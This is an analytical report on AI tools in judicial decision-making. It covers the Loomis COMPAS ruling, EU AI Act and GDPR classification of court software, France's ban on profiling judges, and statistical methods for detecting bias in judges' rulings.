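Timelines are another example. In Quebec, the judge selects the facts and the software may put them in order. Dixon and colleagues would let AI create "timelines of relevant events", which can leave the software to decide what is relevant. When the parties at trial dispute what happened, this gives the software much more of the judge's role than it first appears.

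### Bar groups and the missing evidence

Lawyers' organisations have said more about lawyers' use of AI than about judges'. The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations issued a joint ethics opinion for lawyers in 2024, and Pennsylvania's judicial ethics board suggests that judges consult it, although the opinion does not bind courts. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* records mixed views on whether judges need guidelines. The Law Institute of Victoria, a professional body for lawyers, supported guidelines and wanted them to cover judges, tribunal members and administrative staff.

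The New York State Bar Association came closer to the central problem. Williams reports that one of its committees questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" could work but still told lawyers to vet AI tools for reliability, accuracy and security. The association has also acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

Williams argues that this is a general habit. Legal institutions ask for evidence, such as error rates or lists of tasks nobody should use AI for, and when they cannot get it, they prescribe training, checklists and human review instead. Careful review requires some idea of how often a tool fails and how easy its failures are to spot. Williams is writing about generative AI in legal work, and the criticism applies less fully to risk scores because researchers have published accuracy figures for them, though a judge cannot learn from those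 figures how well she will notice a score's mistakes.

### What New York's bias subcommittee said

The New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence also has a subcommittee on bias and equity, whose report directly addresses prejudice in court decisions. Its discussion of criminal justice starts with human bias and cites, among other figures, a US Sentencing Commission finding that Black men received federal sentences 19.1% longer than those of comparable white men. The subcommittee argues that AI is ethical in criminal cases only if it demonstrably reduces such disparities. This is a higher standard than a promise that a human will make the decision, and unlike that promise, it would allow a court to reject a tool for failing to help.

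Its main concern is "bias laundering", where software turns unequal past treatment into a statistic that looks neutral. In its example, an analytics product shows a lawyer that a judge gives minority defendants longer sentences for a certain offence. The lawyer then advises a minority client to accept a plea deal that the lawyer would advise a similar white client to reject, which harms the minority client even though the data are accurate.

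The subcommittee observes that judges with access to the same kind of product can see data on their own rulings. That is a level 1 report, and it might help a judge correct the pattern that the lawyer was only working around.

"Function creep" is the gradual extension of a tool beyond the purpose for which a court approved it. The subcommittee imagines a program that helps clerks sort files and later begins to produce "complexity scores" that affect which judge gets a case. Similarly, a court might introduce reports on past rulings for private reflection and later use them to assign cases or evaluate judges, without testing whether they are accurate enough for that.

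The subcommittee adds that a fair tool can fail because of the person using it. It cites research from Virginia in which judges followed lenient recommendations less often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. It wants courts to evaluate remedies such as a mandatory, structured review whenever independent models disagree sharply or a judge overrides a lenient recommendation.

Such a review might expose biased overrides, but it would also make following the tool easier than departing from it. A busy judge might accept a recommendation she doubted to avoid the review, and the tool's use would then have become decisional. Because rejecting leniency triggers the review, judges would at least be pressured towards less punishment. A court could reduce this pressure by also reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations, so that agreeing with the tool would not guarantee avoiding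 review.

The subcommittee advises great caution with AI in high-risk decisions such as bail, sentencing and parole, and finds administrative uses less troubling. It reaches no separate conclusion on tools that show judges their own patterns.

### Which reasons count against a pattern flag?

The official bodies give several reasons for keeping decisions with judges, and most of these bodies had chatbots or recommendations in mind. A pattern flag (level 2) differs because it concerns the judge's ruling and can let her choose the outcome.

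Accountability is the most common reason for drawing the line. Quebec's chief judges point out that AI is not accountable in any way and that a judge cannot attribute an error to the tool. This is a weak objection to a tool that flags a ruling the judge has already made, because she is defending her own decision. If the tool recommends or drafts the ruling, she may be answering for reasoning she never did, and holding her responsible does not ensure that she does that work herself.

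The duty to give reasons also counts mainly against recommendations and drafts. New York's bias subcommittee wants judges and litigants to be able to understand how a tool reaches its conclusions. A judge who adopts a recommendation from a secret formula cannot state the real basis of her decision, and a draft supplies reasons that may not be the ones that led her to the ruling. A flag can improve her reasons by prompting her to add an explanation she had left out. It conflicts with this duty only if she changes the ruling and her only reason is that the first version was unusual for her. Her average in other cases is not a reason to shorten this defendant's sentence. She would need to find the mistake that made it too long.

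Judicial independence can be a stronger objection to a flag than to a draft. New York's conduct rules require judges to be faithful to the law and not be swayed by outside interests. A flag may reveal how a judge compares with her colleagues, which a draft order for one case usually does not. If court managers can see the flag, a judge with unusual sentences has an incentive to move towards the average, even in cases where her own sentence was right. The objection is much weaker if only she sees the flag and the court keeps no record of how she responds.

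Another concern is material outside the record. Judges normally decide on evidence and arguments that both sides have had a chance to answer. Dixon and colleagues warn that information or analysis from AI may be "extrajudicial", meaning that the parties never had that chance. Quebec and New York raise the same concern. A flag that compares a sentence with 60 earlier ones brings in 60 cases the parties have not seen, and the defence might have shown that half of them were much less serious. A risk score that both lawyers receive before the hearing at least gives them something to challenge, even if the formula is secret. The concern therefore applies more strongly to a private flag than to a disclosed score or recommendation.

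Some flags avoid this problem. A notice that the judge's bail figure equals the prosecutor's request uses only information already in the file. A report on a year of past rulings, read between cases, is closer to general training than to evidence about a defendant. If a flag does rely on other cases, the court could show it to both sides. New York already has a similar rule for human advice. A judge may consult a disinterested expert on the law if she tells the parties who the expert is, gives them a copy of any written advice and lets them respond. But disclosing the flag would reveal the judge's sentencing pattern to lawyers and perhaps to the press, which brings back the concern about independence. A court that wants comparative flags has to accept one problem or the other to some degree.

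Pennsylvania's board gives public confidence as its reason for keeping judgment with judges, and the English position statement also mentions it. This is a prediction about how people will react, and the evidence is mixed. New York's bias subcommittee cites a study in which Black participants trusted AI-assisted judicial decisions more than other participants did. It links this to a survey in which 87% of Black adults and 61% of white adults said that the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly. People who distrust judges may welcome a check on them. A tool that only flags possible bias seems less likely to damage confidence than one that makes the ruling, although the public might react badly if a judge had ignored repeated warnings about a racial pattern.

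### One flag under four rules

Suppose a judge has written a 24-month sentence for burglary into a draft judgment. Before she signs, software flags the sentence as well above her usual range for similar burglaries and prompts her to identify what distinguishes the case. A second version of the tool adds "consider 16 months", which turns the flag into a recommendation.

| Rule | May she use the flag? | May she use it with "consider 16 months"? |
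|---|---|---|
| Outcome (West Virginia) | Probably, since she had already chosen a sentence | Probably not, if the suggestion helps her reach a new one |
| Task (Quebec) | No, if the tool is generative AI, because it would have to read a draft judgment | No, and the suggestion would also steer the outcome |
| Delegation (New York) | Probably, if the comparison is not improper outside information | Only if she works out the new sentence herself |
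| Final responsibility (Dixon and colleagues) | Yes, with great caution | Yes, with great caution |

West Virginia's answer is less certain if the judge revises the sentence. She reached 24 months alone, but if she changes it to 18 after seeing the flag, the software has contributed to the final sentence. The Commission advises judges to decide first but does not say whether they may change their minds afterwards, though a rule that allows flags has to allow them some influence.

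In Quebec, the Cour supérieure and the other courts limit their guidelines to generative AI. The guidelines would therefore cover a chatbot that compared a judge's proposed sentence with past sentences, but not a simple program that made the same comparison using a table, even though both could affect the judge in the same way. A secure tool authorised by the courts would remove much of the concern about confidentiality. But a flag suggesting that a judge had given too much weight to a defendant's unemployment would still touch on the relevance of facts, which the guidelines reserve for the judge.

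The New York judge has not delegated any decision by reading the first flag. If the tool is generative AI, she must also use an approved product, and she cannot enter an unpublished draft into a public chatbot. The outside cases are harder to settle because the New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence tells judges to keep "improper external information" out of their decisions but does not say whether their own sentencing history counts.

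Dixon and colleagues hold the judge responsible for the sentence in both versions, whether it is 24 months, 16 months or anything between, and whether she reconsidered or simply accepted the suggestion. Responsibility alone gives her no reason to treat the two versions differently, though their warnings about anchoring and testing might lead a careful judge to do so.

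## When does the law treat advice as a decision?

Ethics rules tell judges to decide for themselves, but a court reviewing a sentence or a regulator classifying software needs a test that an outsider can apply. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether the judge had given reasons that could support the sentence without the risk score. Under the EU's AI Act, the answer depends mainly on what the developer intended the tool to do, and under EU data protection law, on how heavily people rely on its output. The same risk score can therefore count as lawful advice under one test and as a decision under another.

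### *Loomis*: a score may inform a sentence but not determine it

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the leading American case on risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors alleged that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent, two of the less serious charges. The plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the other three.

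A pre-sentence report included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that ProPublica had studied in Florida. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report contained a caution that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

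Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He first objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could verify its 21 questions and answers, such as his number of past arrests. That would let him correct a wrong answer, but not show that the formula gave an answer too much weight.

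He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that young, unemployed offenders with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that letting such a score determine a sentence would raise due process problems. But it thought the score could give the judge a fuller picture of the offender if it was one factor among several.

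Loomis's third objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. It did not consider whether the practice violated equal protection, because he had not raised that claim.

The court also limited how judges may use the COMPAS score because sentences are meant partly to punish and deter, and an estimate of future risk cannot show how much punishment a past crime deserves. Judges may consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting conditions of supervision, or assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender is supervised in the community.

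These rules are hard to separate. If a judge concludes that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that contributes to that conclusion also contributes to the decision to imprison. The judge who sentenced Loomis had cited his score as a reason for ruling out probation.

The court also required a written warning in any pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS scores. It lists the limits on their use and should tell the judge that:

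- the developer has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately labels minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
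- the developer built it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the developer had said the last of these himself.

A warning may make a judge more careful, but it doesn't let anyone else see how much weight the judge gave the score. In this case, the main evidence of this was the judge's own account. At a later hearing, he said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". He may have been right, but he could not decide the case again as if he had never seen the score, and a score can anchor a judge's decision even when the judge rejects it.

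The corroboration was also weaker than it sounds, because COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, which was one of the judge's other reasons. A score based on past arrests will usually match the assessment of a judge who has just read about them. The court required judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence, but they can easily do so for an offender with a long record, however much the score influenced them.

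All seven justices agreed on the result, but two wrote separately about this problem. Chief Justice Roggensack said that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it for the sentence. Her distinction is close to the one between advisory and decisional use, but a transcript in which a judge mentions a score may look the same either way. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. That explanation would show whether a judge understood the score, but not how much it changed the sentence. A provisional sentence that the judge recorded before seeing the score would be better evidence of its effect.

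Abrahamson also thought that the justices did not understand COMPAS well enough. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet had refused a brief from Northpointe.

Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) described a trial court that "considers—but does not base the sentence upon" a risk assessment. The Court declined in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

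### The AI Act: what is the tool for?

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems. Its *Annex III* lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular set of facts.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat these as alternatives, so helping with either is enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national regulators to follow the guidelines. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

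Under the draft, point 8(a) can apply to a tool even when a judge stays in charge, because only the tool's intended purpose counts. A tool can also assist a judge without recommending a decision, so point 8(a) probably covers risk scores (level 3) intended for judges, as well as recommendations (level 4) and draft rulings (level 5).

Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes purely administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments. According to the same recital, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create prohibitions, and no article of the Act specifically bans automatic judgments.

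Article 6(3) then exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, on the basis that they do not materially influence decisions. The exemptions cover:

- narrow procedural tasks;
- improvements to the result of a completed human activity;
- preparatory tasks;
- the detection of "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns".

The last exemption is the most relevant to bias-reduction tools. The Act gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Such a tool must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

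The Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. The person must already have finished the assessment, and the software may only compare it with earlier decisions. The software may not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new result. It should also explain any discrepancy, so that the reviewer can consider it alongside everything that went into the original assessment.

A system cannot be exempted if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, reliability or performance at work. A risk score profiles the defendant, so a score covered by point 8(a) would always be high-risk.

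Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule them and penalize misclassification.

Courts can still use a high-risk tool, but its developer has to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. People affected by a decision based on the tool's output can also ask for an explanation of the role it played. Such a right would have helped Loomis, who knew his score but not what difference it had made to his sentence.

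These obligations apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Modulos, an AI governance company, says that systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, but that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A tool that a court installs in 2027 might therefore operate for more than two years before the obligations apply to it.

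The amending regulation also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its reasoning concerns bias in AI systems and their use, so a court that wanted to check whether a judge's rulings vary with defendants' ethnicity would have to argue that the provision covers human bias, or find another legal basis for using the data.

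### A report, a warning and a profile

A yearly report on past bail decisions (level 1) is probably not high-risk. A judge who reads it between cases is not using it to interpret evidence or apply the law to anybody, so it may fall outside point 8(a). If a regulator disagreed, the natural defence would be the exemption for decision-making patterns. The European Commission gives a similar example of software that analyses civil servants' completed eligibility checks for quality assurance, without suggesting outcomes in live cases or evaluating individual staff. The report would be more likely to count as high-risk if court managers used it to evaluate judges, because Annex III separately covers some tools that monitor people's performance at work.

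A warning during deliberation is more likely to be high-risk. If software flags a judge's provisional bail figure as high while she is still weighing the evidence, she has not completed an assessment, so the exemption for pattern detection does not apply.

A 24-month burglary sentence that the judge has written into a draft judgment but not yet signed is a borderline case. The Commission regards an assessment as complete once all the necessary steps have been taken, and she has arguably taken them. It also exempts a comparable tool that checks a judge's draft for factual questions she has not addressed. A flag showing how her sentence departs from earlier ones could therefore be exempt too, provided that she properly reviews the case before changing anything. If the flag added "consider 16 months", the software would be proposing a new assessment and would no longer be exempt.

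The profiling clause can prevent a tool that profiles a named judge from being exempt. The Commission gives the example of recruitment software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The software could have qualified for the exemption for patterns, but evaluating the recruiters counts as profiling. A tool that described a judge as severe towards young men, or predicted her next ruling, would probably not qualify for the same reason. It is less clear whether a simple count of her rulings would be profiling, because the Commission says that profiling must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person.

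The profiling clause only removes an exemption, however. A profile that is not intended to assist with cases may fall outside point 8(a), and its developer would then not need the exemption. The clause matters more for flags about live cases. A precise flag may make it easier for a judge to correct a habit, but a tool that evaluates her more closely has a weaker claim to the exemption.

### The Commission's court examples

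The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* sets out how the draft guidelines would apply to tools that courts might use.

| Tool | Treatment in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts, submissions and case law | High-risk | It helps to interpret the facts and law and to apply the law |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It assists with the core judicial task |
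| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) | It organises material without evaluating it |
| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt | The task is narrow or preparatory, unless the tool also recommends whether to admit the claim |
| Proofreads a judge's draft | Exempt | It improves completed work without changing the content |
| Lists factual questions that a draft leaves out | Exempt | It checks completed work, as long as it does not suggest answers |

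These categories determine the developer's obligations, but a court can impose stricter rules on its judges. Quebec's courts, for example, do not let judges use generative AI to proofread draft judgments, a use the Commission considers harmless enough to exempt.

Developers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a tool into parts. One example is a system for repetitive cases that groups claims by their facts, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the ruling. On its own, grouping the claims could be exempt as a preparatory task, but the Commission assesses the three functions together because their combined output may influence the outcome.

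Software that drafts small claims decisions or orders to pay undisputed debts is not exempt. The Commission cites the software's "proximity to the decision-making and impact on the decision". Drafting a decision is more than a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the judge has not yet completed an assessment that the software could improve or compare with earlier cases. The small sums reassured one of the UK judges, but they make no difference to the exemption. They limit the harm a mistake can do without changing how much of the decision the software has prepared.

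### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Because of the word "solely", the article seems not to cover tools at levels 1 to 5, since a judge still makes the ruling.

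In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice interpreted the article more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA supplied lenders with scores estimating how likely people were to repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

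The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know the formula.

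The same reasoning could apply in civil courts. Suppose a court buys scores that estimate whether tenants in arrears will pay if given more time, and its judges evict nearly everyone with a low score. A tenant could argue that the score was the decision, even though a judge signed every order. That argument would rest on a pattern across many cases, whereas the Wisconsin court relied largely on what one judge said about his own thinking.

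A high rate of agreement would not be conclusive, though, since judges can independently reach the same results as a score. The EU Court did not set a percentage. A court would need other evidence, such as how long judges spent on the files or what they did when the score was wrong.

### The gap in criminal cases

The GDPR does not apply when courts and other authorities process personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling therefore do not directly cover bail and sentencing, the decisions for which developers built the best-known risk scores.

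A separate directive on data protection in law enforcement fills part of the gap. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, with at least a right to human intervention. The wording is close enough to Article 22 that the EU Court might treat a score as a decision here too, but *SCHUFA* did not settle the question. Data protection authorities also cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial role, so a defendant would normally have to raise the point with a judge.

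The AI Act covers criminal courts through point 8(a) of Annex III, and a separate entry in the annex covers reoffending assessments by law enforcement authorities. But the Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer how to produce an output. A risk score that a clerk could add up by hand from a table of points might not qualify. Defendants could then have less protection from a hand-calculated score than from one produced by an AI system, even if judges followed both equally closely.

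### France's ban on profiling judges

In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the identity data of judges and court registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The ban also covers reuse that has this effect unintentionally. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiling could put pressure on judges or encourage litigants to choose a court strategically.

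A company therefore cannot use published French judgments to sell lawyers a report showing that a named judge gives minority defendants longer sentences, the kind of report that worried New York's bias subcommittee. Academics and journalists cannot publish such a comparison either, which makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a judge is biased.

The law is less clear about level 1 reports that the courts produce themselves. In French administrative law, "reuse" generally means using public information for a purpose outside the public service that produced it. A court that privately showed a judge her own figures could argue that this was part of running the justice system rather than reuse. But the ban has no explicit exception for a judge who asks to see her own record, and an outside company that prepared the report would take a greater risk than the court.

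The safest report would reveal inconsistency between judges without identifying them. It could show, for instance, that pretrial detention rates for burglary suspects range from 20% to 60% among the judges in one court. A judge who wanted to know where she stood in that range would have to count her own cases.

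## Can a tool reduce bias by only pointing out patterns?

A judge who counts her own cases could learn that she detains more burglary suspects than her colleagues do. She couldn't tell from this whether she is biased, because her suspects may have had longer records. Reports on past rulings (level 1) and flags during a case (level 2) therefore have to separate a judge's habits from differences between cases. Researchers can do this fairly well across thousands of rulings, but much less well for one judge. Even when the two are separated, the tools reduce bias only if judges who learn of a bad habit change it. There appears to be no field test of whether judges who see their own patterns then rule more fairly.

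### How a detector works

The economist Daniel Chen (2018), in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, sorts the facts that might predict a ruling into two groups. X stands for facts that should matter, such as the seriousness of the offence, and W for facts that should not, such as the defendant's race or the time of day. A ruling Y then has this form:

Y = f(X) + ε

Here f(X) is the part of the ruling that the relevant facts explain, and ε is the part they don't explain. If judges treat people equally, W should not help predict ε, and rulings should not be more erratic for one group than for another.

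To build a detector, developers collect past rulings, choose which facts count as relevant (X), and fit a model that predicts each ruling from them. They then subtract the prediction from the actual ruling and test whether W, such as the defendant's neighbourhood, predicts the remainder. Suppose that, based on charges, criminal records and missed court dates, the model predicts that a judge will detain 50% of defendants from each of two neighbourhoods. If she detains 60% from one and 50% from the other, the relevant facts do not explain the ten-point gap. Statisticians usually fit X and W together instead, because fitting X alone can attribute part of the neighbourhood's effect to a relevant fact that is more common there, which understates the gap.

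Somebody has to decide which facts belong in X. Chen's principle is that people should answer only for what they can control. This works for race, but not for an asylum applicant's nationality, which she did not choose but which may be highly relevant to the danger she faces at home. Criminal records cause the opposite problem because the law treats them as relevant. A detector will therefore count extra detention based on them as justified, even when it results from uneven policing.

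Facts missing from the database can also make a detector's results misleading. If a defendant threatened a witness and the database has no field for threats, the decision to detain him looks unexplained. Random assignment of cases helps, because over many cases each judge in a court should see about the same number of threats. A detector can then fairly compare the gap in one judge's detention rates between two neighbourhoods with her colleagues' gaps. Showing that the gap itself is unfair is harder, because threats may be more common among defendants from one neighbourhood.

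Some detectors look for rulings far from the usual one instead of testing for W. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making") describes a neural network that learned from 460,486 Chinese judgments to predict sentences, and a measure for picking out cases where the real sentence deviates from the prediction. Legal experts reviewed two of those cases, which is too few to show how often the flags are right. Such a detector also uses common practice as its standard, so if all but one of the judges in a court gave an ethnic group longer sentences, it could flag the one who didn't.

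Chen reports that US asylum decisions vary with factors that should be irrelevant. In a sample of 106,071 decisions, judges were one to two percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, perhaps because they expect grants and denials to alternate. In another sample of 22,282, they were 3.7 points more likely to grant it the day after a football win than after a loss, although this effect almost disappeared when the applicant had a lawyer. Effects this small can be detected across a whole court system but not in one judge's record. Flagging a pattern could even make the bias worse, since telling a judge that she has granted the last three applications might encourage her to refuse the fourth.

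### Predicting asylum decisions before the hearing

Many influences on a judge will never appear in a database. In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses* (2018), Chen proposes looking for them indirectly, by detecting judges who seem indifferent to the facts. If software can predict a judge's decision before she has heard the case, the hearing may be making little difference.

Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, including Chen, tried this on 602,500 US asylum records in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017). They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on four-fifths of the records and tested it on the rest.

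| What the model knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The judge | 71% |
| The judge and the date of the notice to appear | 73% |
| The judge and the applicant's nationality | 76% |
| The judge, the nationality and the date | 78% |
| All the features in the study | 82% |

These figures are less dramatic than they look. Judges refused 65% of the applications, so a program that always predicted refusal would be right that often. Knowing the judge's identity raised accuracy by only six points. Knowing the applicant's nationality raised it by another five, but nationality can be a good reason for a decision. Judges granted asylum to 53% of Chinese applicants and under 9% of Salvadorans, and some of that gap may reflect differences in the danger they faced.

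The differences between judges are more worrying. According to *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts*, a set of research slides, one San Francisco judge grants 90.6% of asylum applications and another grants 2.9%. Each court assigns cases at random, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. At least one of these judges must be far from applying the law correctly, but the figures don't show which.

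Dunn and colleagues also found that highly predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearings before deciding, which is consistent with snap or predetermined judgments. But part of this predictability comes from grant rates alone. If a judge grants 3% of applications, always guessing denial will be right 97% of the time, even if she studies every file. Chen adds that judges who grant asylum more often hold more hearings, possibly to collect support for their decisions, so extra hearings don't necessarily show an open mind.

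Chen's comparison between the start and end of a case is weaker evidence. He reports that the model is 78% accurate when a case opens and 82% accurate when it is complete, which would suggest that little of what happened in between affected the outcome. But Dunn and colleagues, who report the same two figures, say in their discussion that the fuller model used information available on the day the case opened. If so, the comparison cannot show what the hearings added. Even if Chen's description is right, the listed features do not include the applicant's testimony, which is much of what a judge learns at a hearing.

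In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen suggests that both high and low predictability can be signs of indifference. A judge whose decisions are easy to predict may be ignoring the facts. When the facts do not push a judge strongly either way, her mood or the weather has more influence, which can make her decisions harder to predict. But a judge who decides carefully could also show either pattern, so predictability alone is not a good enough reason to flag anyone.

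Chen also suggests a better test, which is to compare a judge's actual decisions with those predicted by a model of her. If her decisions turn out better, she is probably using something valuable that the database lacks. If they turn out worse, irrelevant influences are the likelier explanation. The test requires some way to measure which decisions are better. For bail, researchers can count the released defendants who missed court, but they cannot observe what detained defendants would have done. In asylum cases, nobody routinely finds out whether the people a judge refused were later persecuted.

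Dunn and colleagues suggest that a judge could enter the basic facts of a case and receive a prediction of her own decision. UNC Law's *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary* (2019) quotes a similar proposal by Chen to tell judges what a model predicts and intervene before they rule. The effect of such a prediction depends heavily on when the judge sees it. If she reads "You refuse 88% of cases like this" before the hearing, she may anchor on the number, and it is close to a recommendation drawn from her own past decisions. If she reads it after reaching a provisional view, it can prompt her to check whether she is merely repeating her usual answer. A more cautious tool would tell her only that the case looks close. That would direct her attention to the cases where Chen expects mood to matter most, without suggesting an outcome.

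### How often would a flag be wrong?

Suppose 20 of a court system's 200 judges treat two groups differently without good reason. A test that correctly flags 80% of those judges and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 16 of the 20 and 9 of the other 180. Of the 25 flagged judges, 9 (36%) would be flagged wrongly, and the test would miss four of the judges who treat the groups differently without good reason.

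Repeating the test on new cases would remove most false alarms caused by chance. On average, about 13 of the 20 judges with a disparity would be flagged both times, along with fewer than one of the other 180. But a false alarm caused by a fact missing from the database could recur every year.

A test this accurate also needs more decisions than many judges make. Suppose a judge detains 60% of one group and 50% of another in comparable cases. The usual formula for the number of decisions needed from each group is:

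n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting gaps in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, n = 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 decisions per group. A judge who made 200 such decisions a year, half of them in each group, would need almost four years to reach that number. To detect a gap between 55% and 50%, she would need more than 15 years.

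If the court tested her after one year, it would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the ten-point gap. A flag would also overstate the gap, because with 100 decisions per group, the observed gap must be nearly 14 points to trigger one. An honest yearly report would therefore show the range of gaps consistent with each judge's record, and for many judges that range would include zero.

Studies of real judges suggest that large individual departures are uncommon. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, used judges' early citation habits to predict their later decisions in 112,312 US civil lawsuits. Across all judgments, these habits significantly predicted decisions for 6–8% of judges. If the test had a 5% false positive rate, chance could account for most of that share.

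Wu (吴) (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing and found that which judge heard the case explained 5–11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, but a small number departed from it markedly, some of them for several types of offence. Wu proposes concentrating on those who did so for several types. This would reduce false alarms, because the same departure in theft, fraud and robbery cases is less likely to be chance, but it still relies on the norm being right.

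### Braswell's four checkpoints

Dominguez Braswell's August 2026 proposal relies less on counting cases. She argues that a ruling rests on dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first and which facts deserve attention, so much of the decision is made before the judge formally rules. A law clerk's memo doesn't show all the choices the clerk made in writing it, and the judge seldom examines them one by one. AI that produces a polished analysis in seconds can hide even more of these choices. She wants software to pause at the choices most likely to change a decision's direction, and gives four examples.

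| Checkpoint | What the software does | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Issue framing | Has the judge frame the issue before it offers anything, then shows her version next to the parties' | If her version closely tracks one side's brief, is that framing right, or has she anchored on it? |
| First instinct | Records her tentative view after a first pass and shows it to her later | If her analysis matches it exactly, is that confidence or untested bias? |
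| Body of work | Looks for patterns in her earlier decisions | Does she keep crediting the same authority, lean one way too often, or reason inconsistently in similar cases? |
| Assumptions | Points out facts she seems to be assuming | Does the record support them? |

Three of the checkpoints work within a single case, so they do not need hundreds of earlier decisions. But they target anchoring and careless reasoning, and could easily miss disparities between groups. A judge might frame every issue independently, test every first instinct and still be harsher towards Black defendants. Only the body-of-work checkpoint could reveal this, and a judge with a varied caseload may never decide enough comparable cases for it to do so.

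Dominguez Braswell prefers questions to conclusions partly because the software's observations are imperfect micro-judgments too. A question can still contain a diagnosis, as "Have you anchored on the prosecutor's figure?" does. "How did you arrive at this figure?" leaves the judge to find any problem herself, but it is also easier to dismiss with a stock answer.

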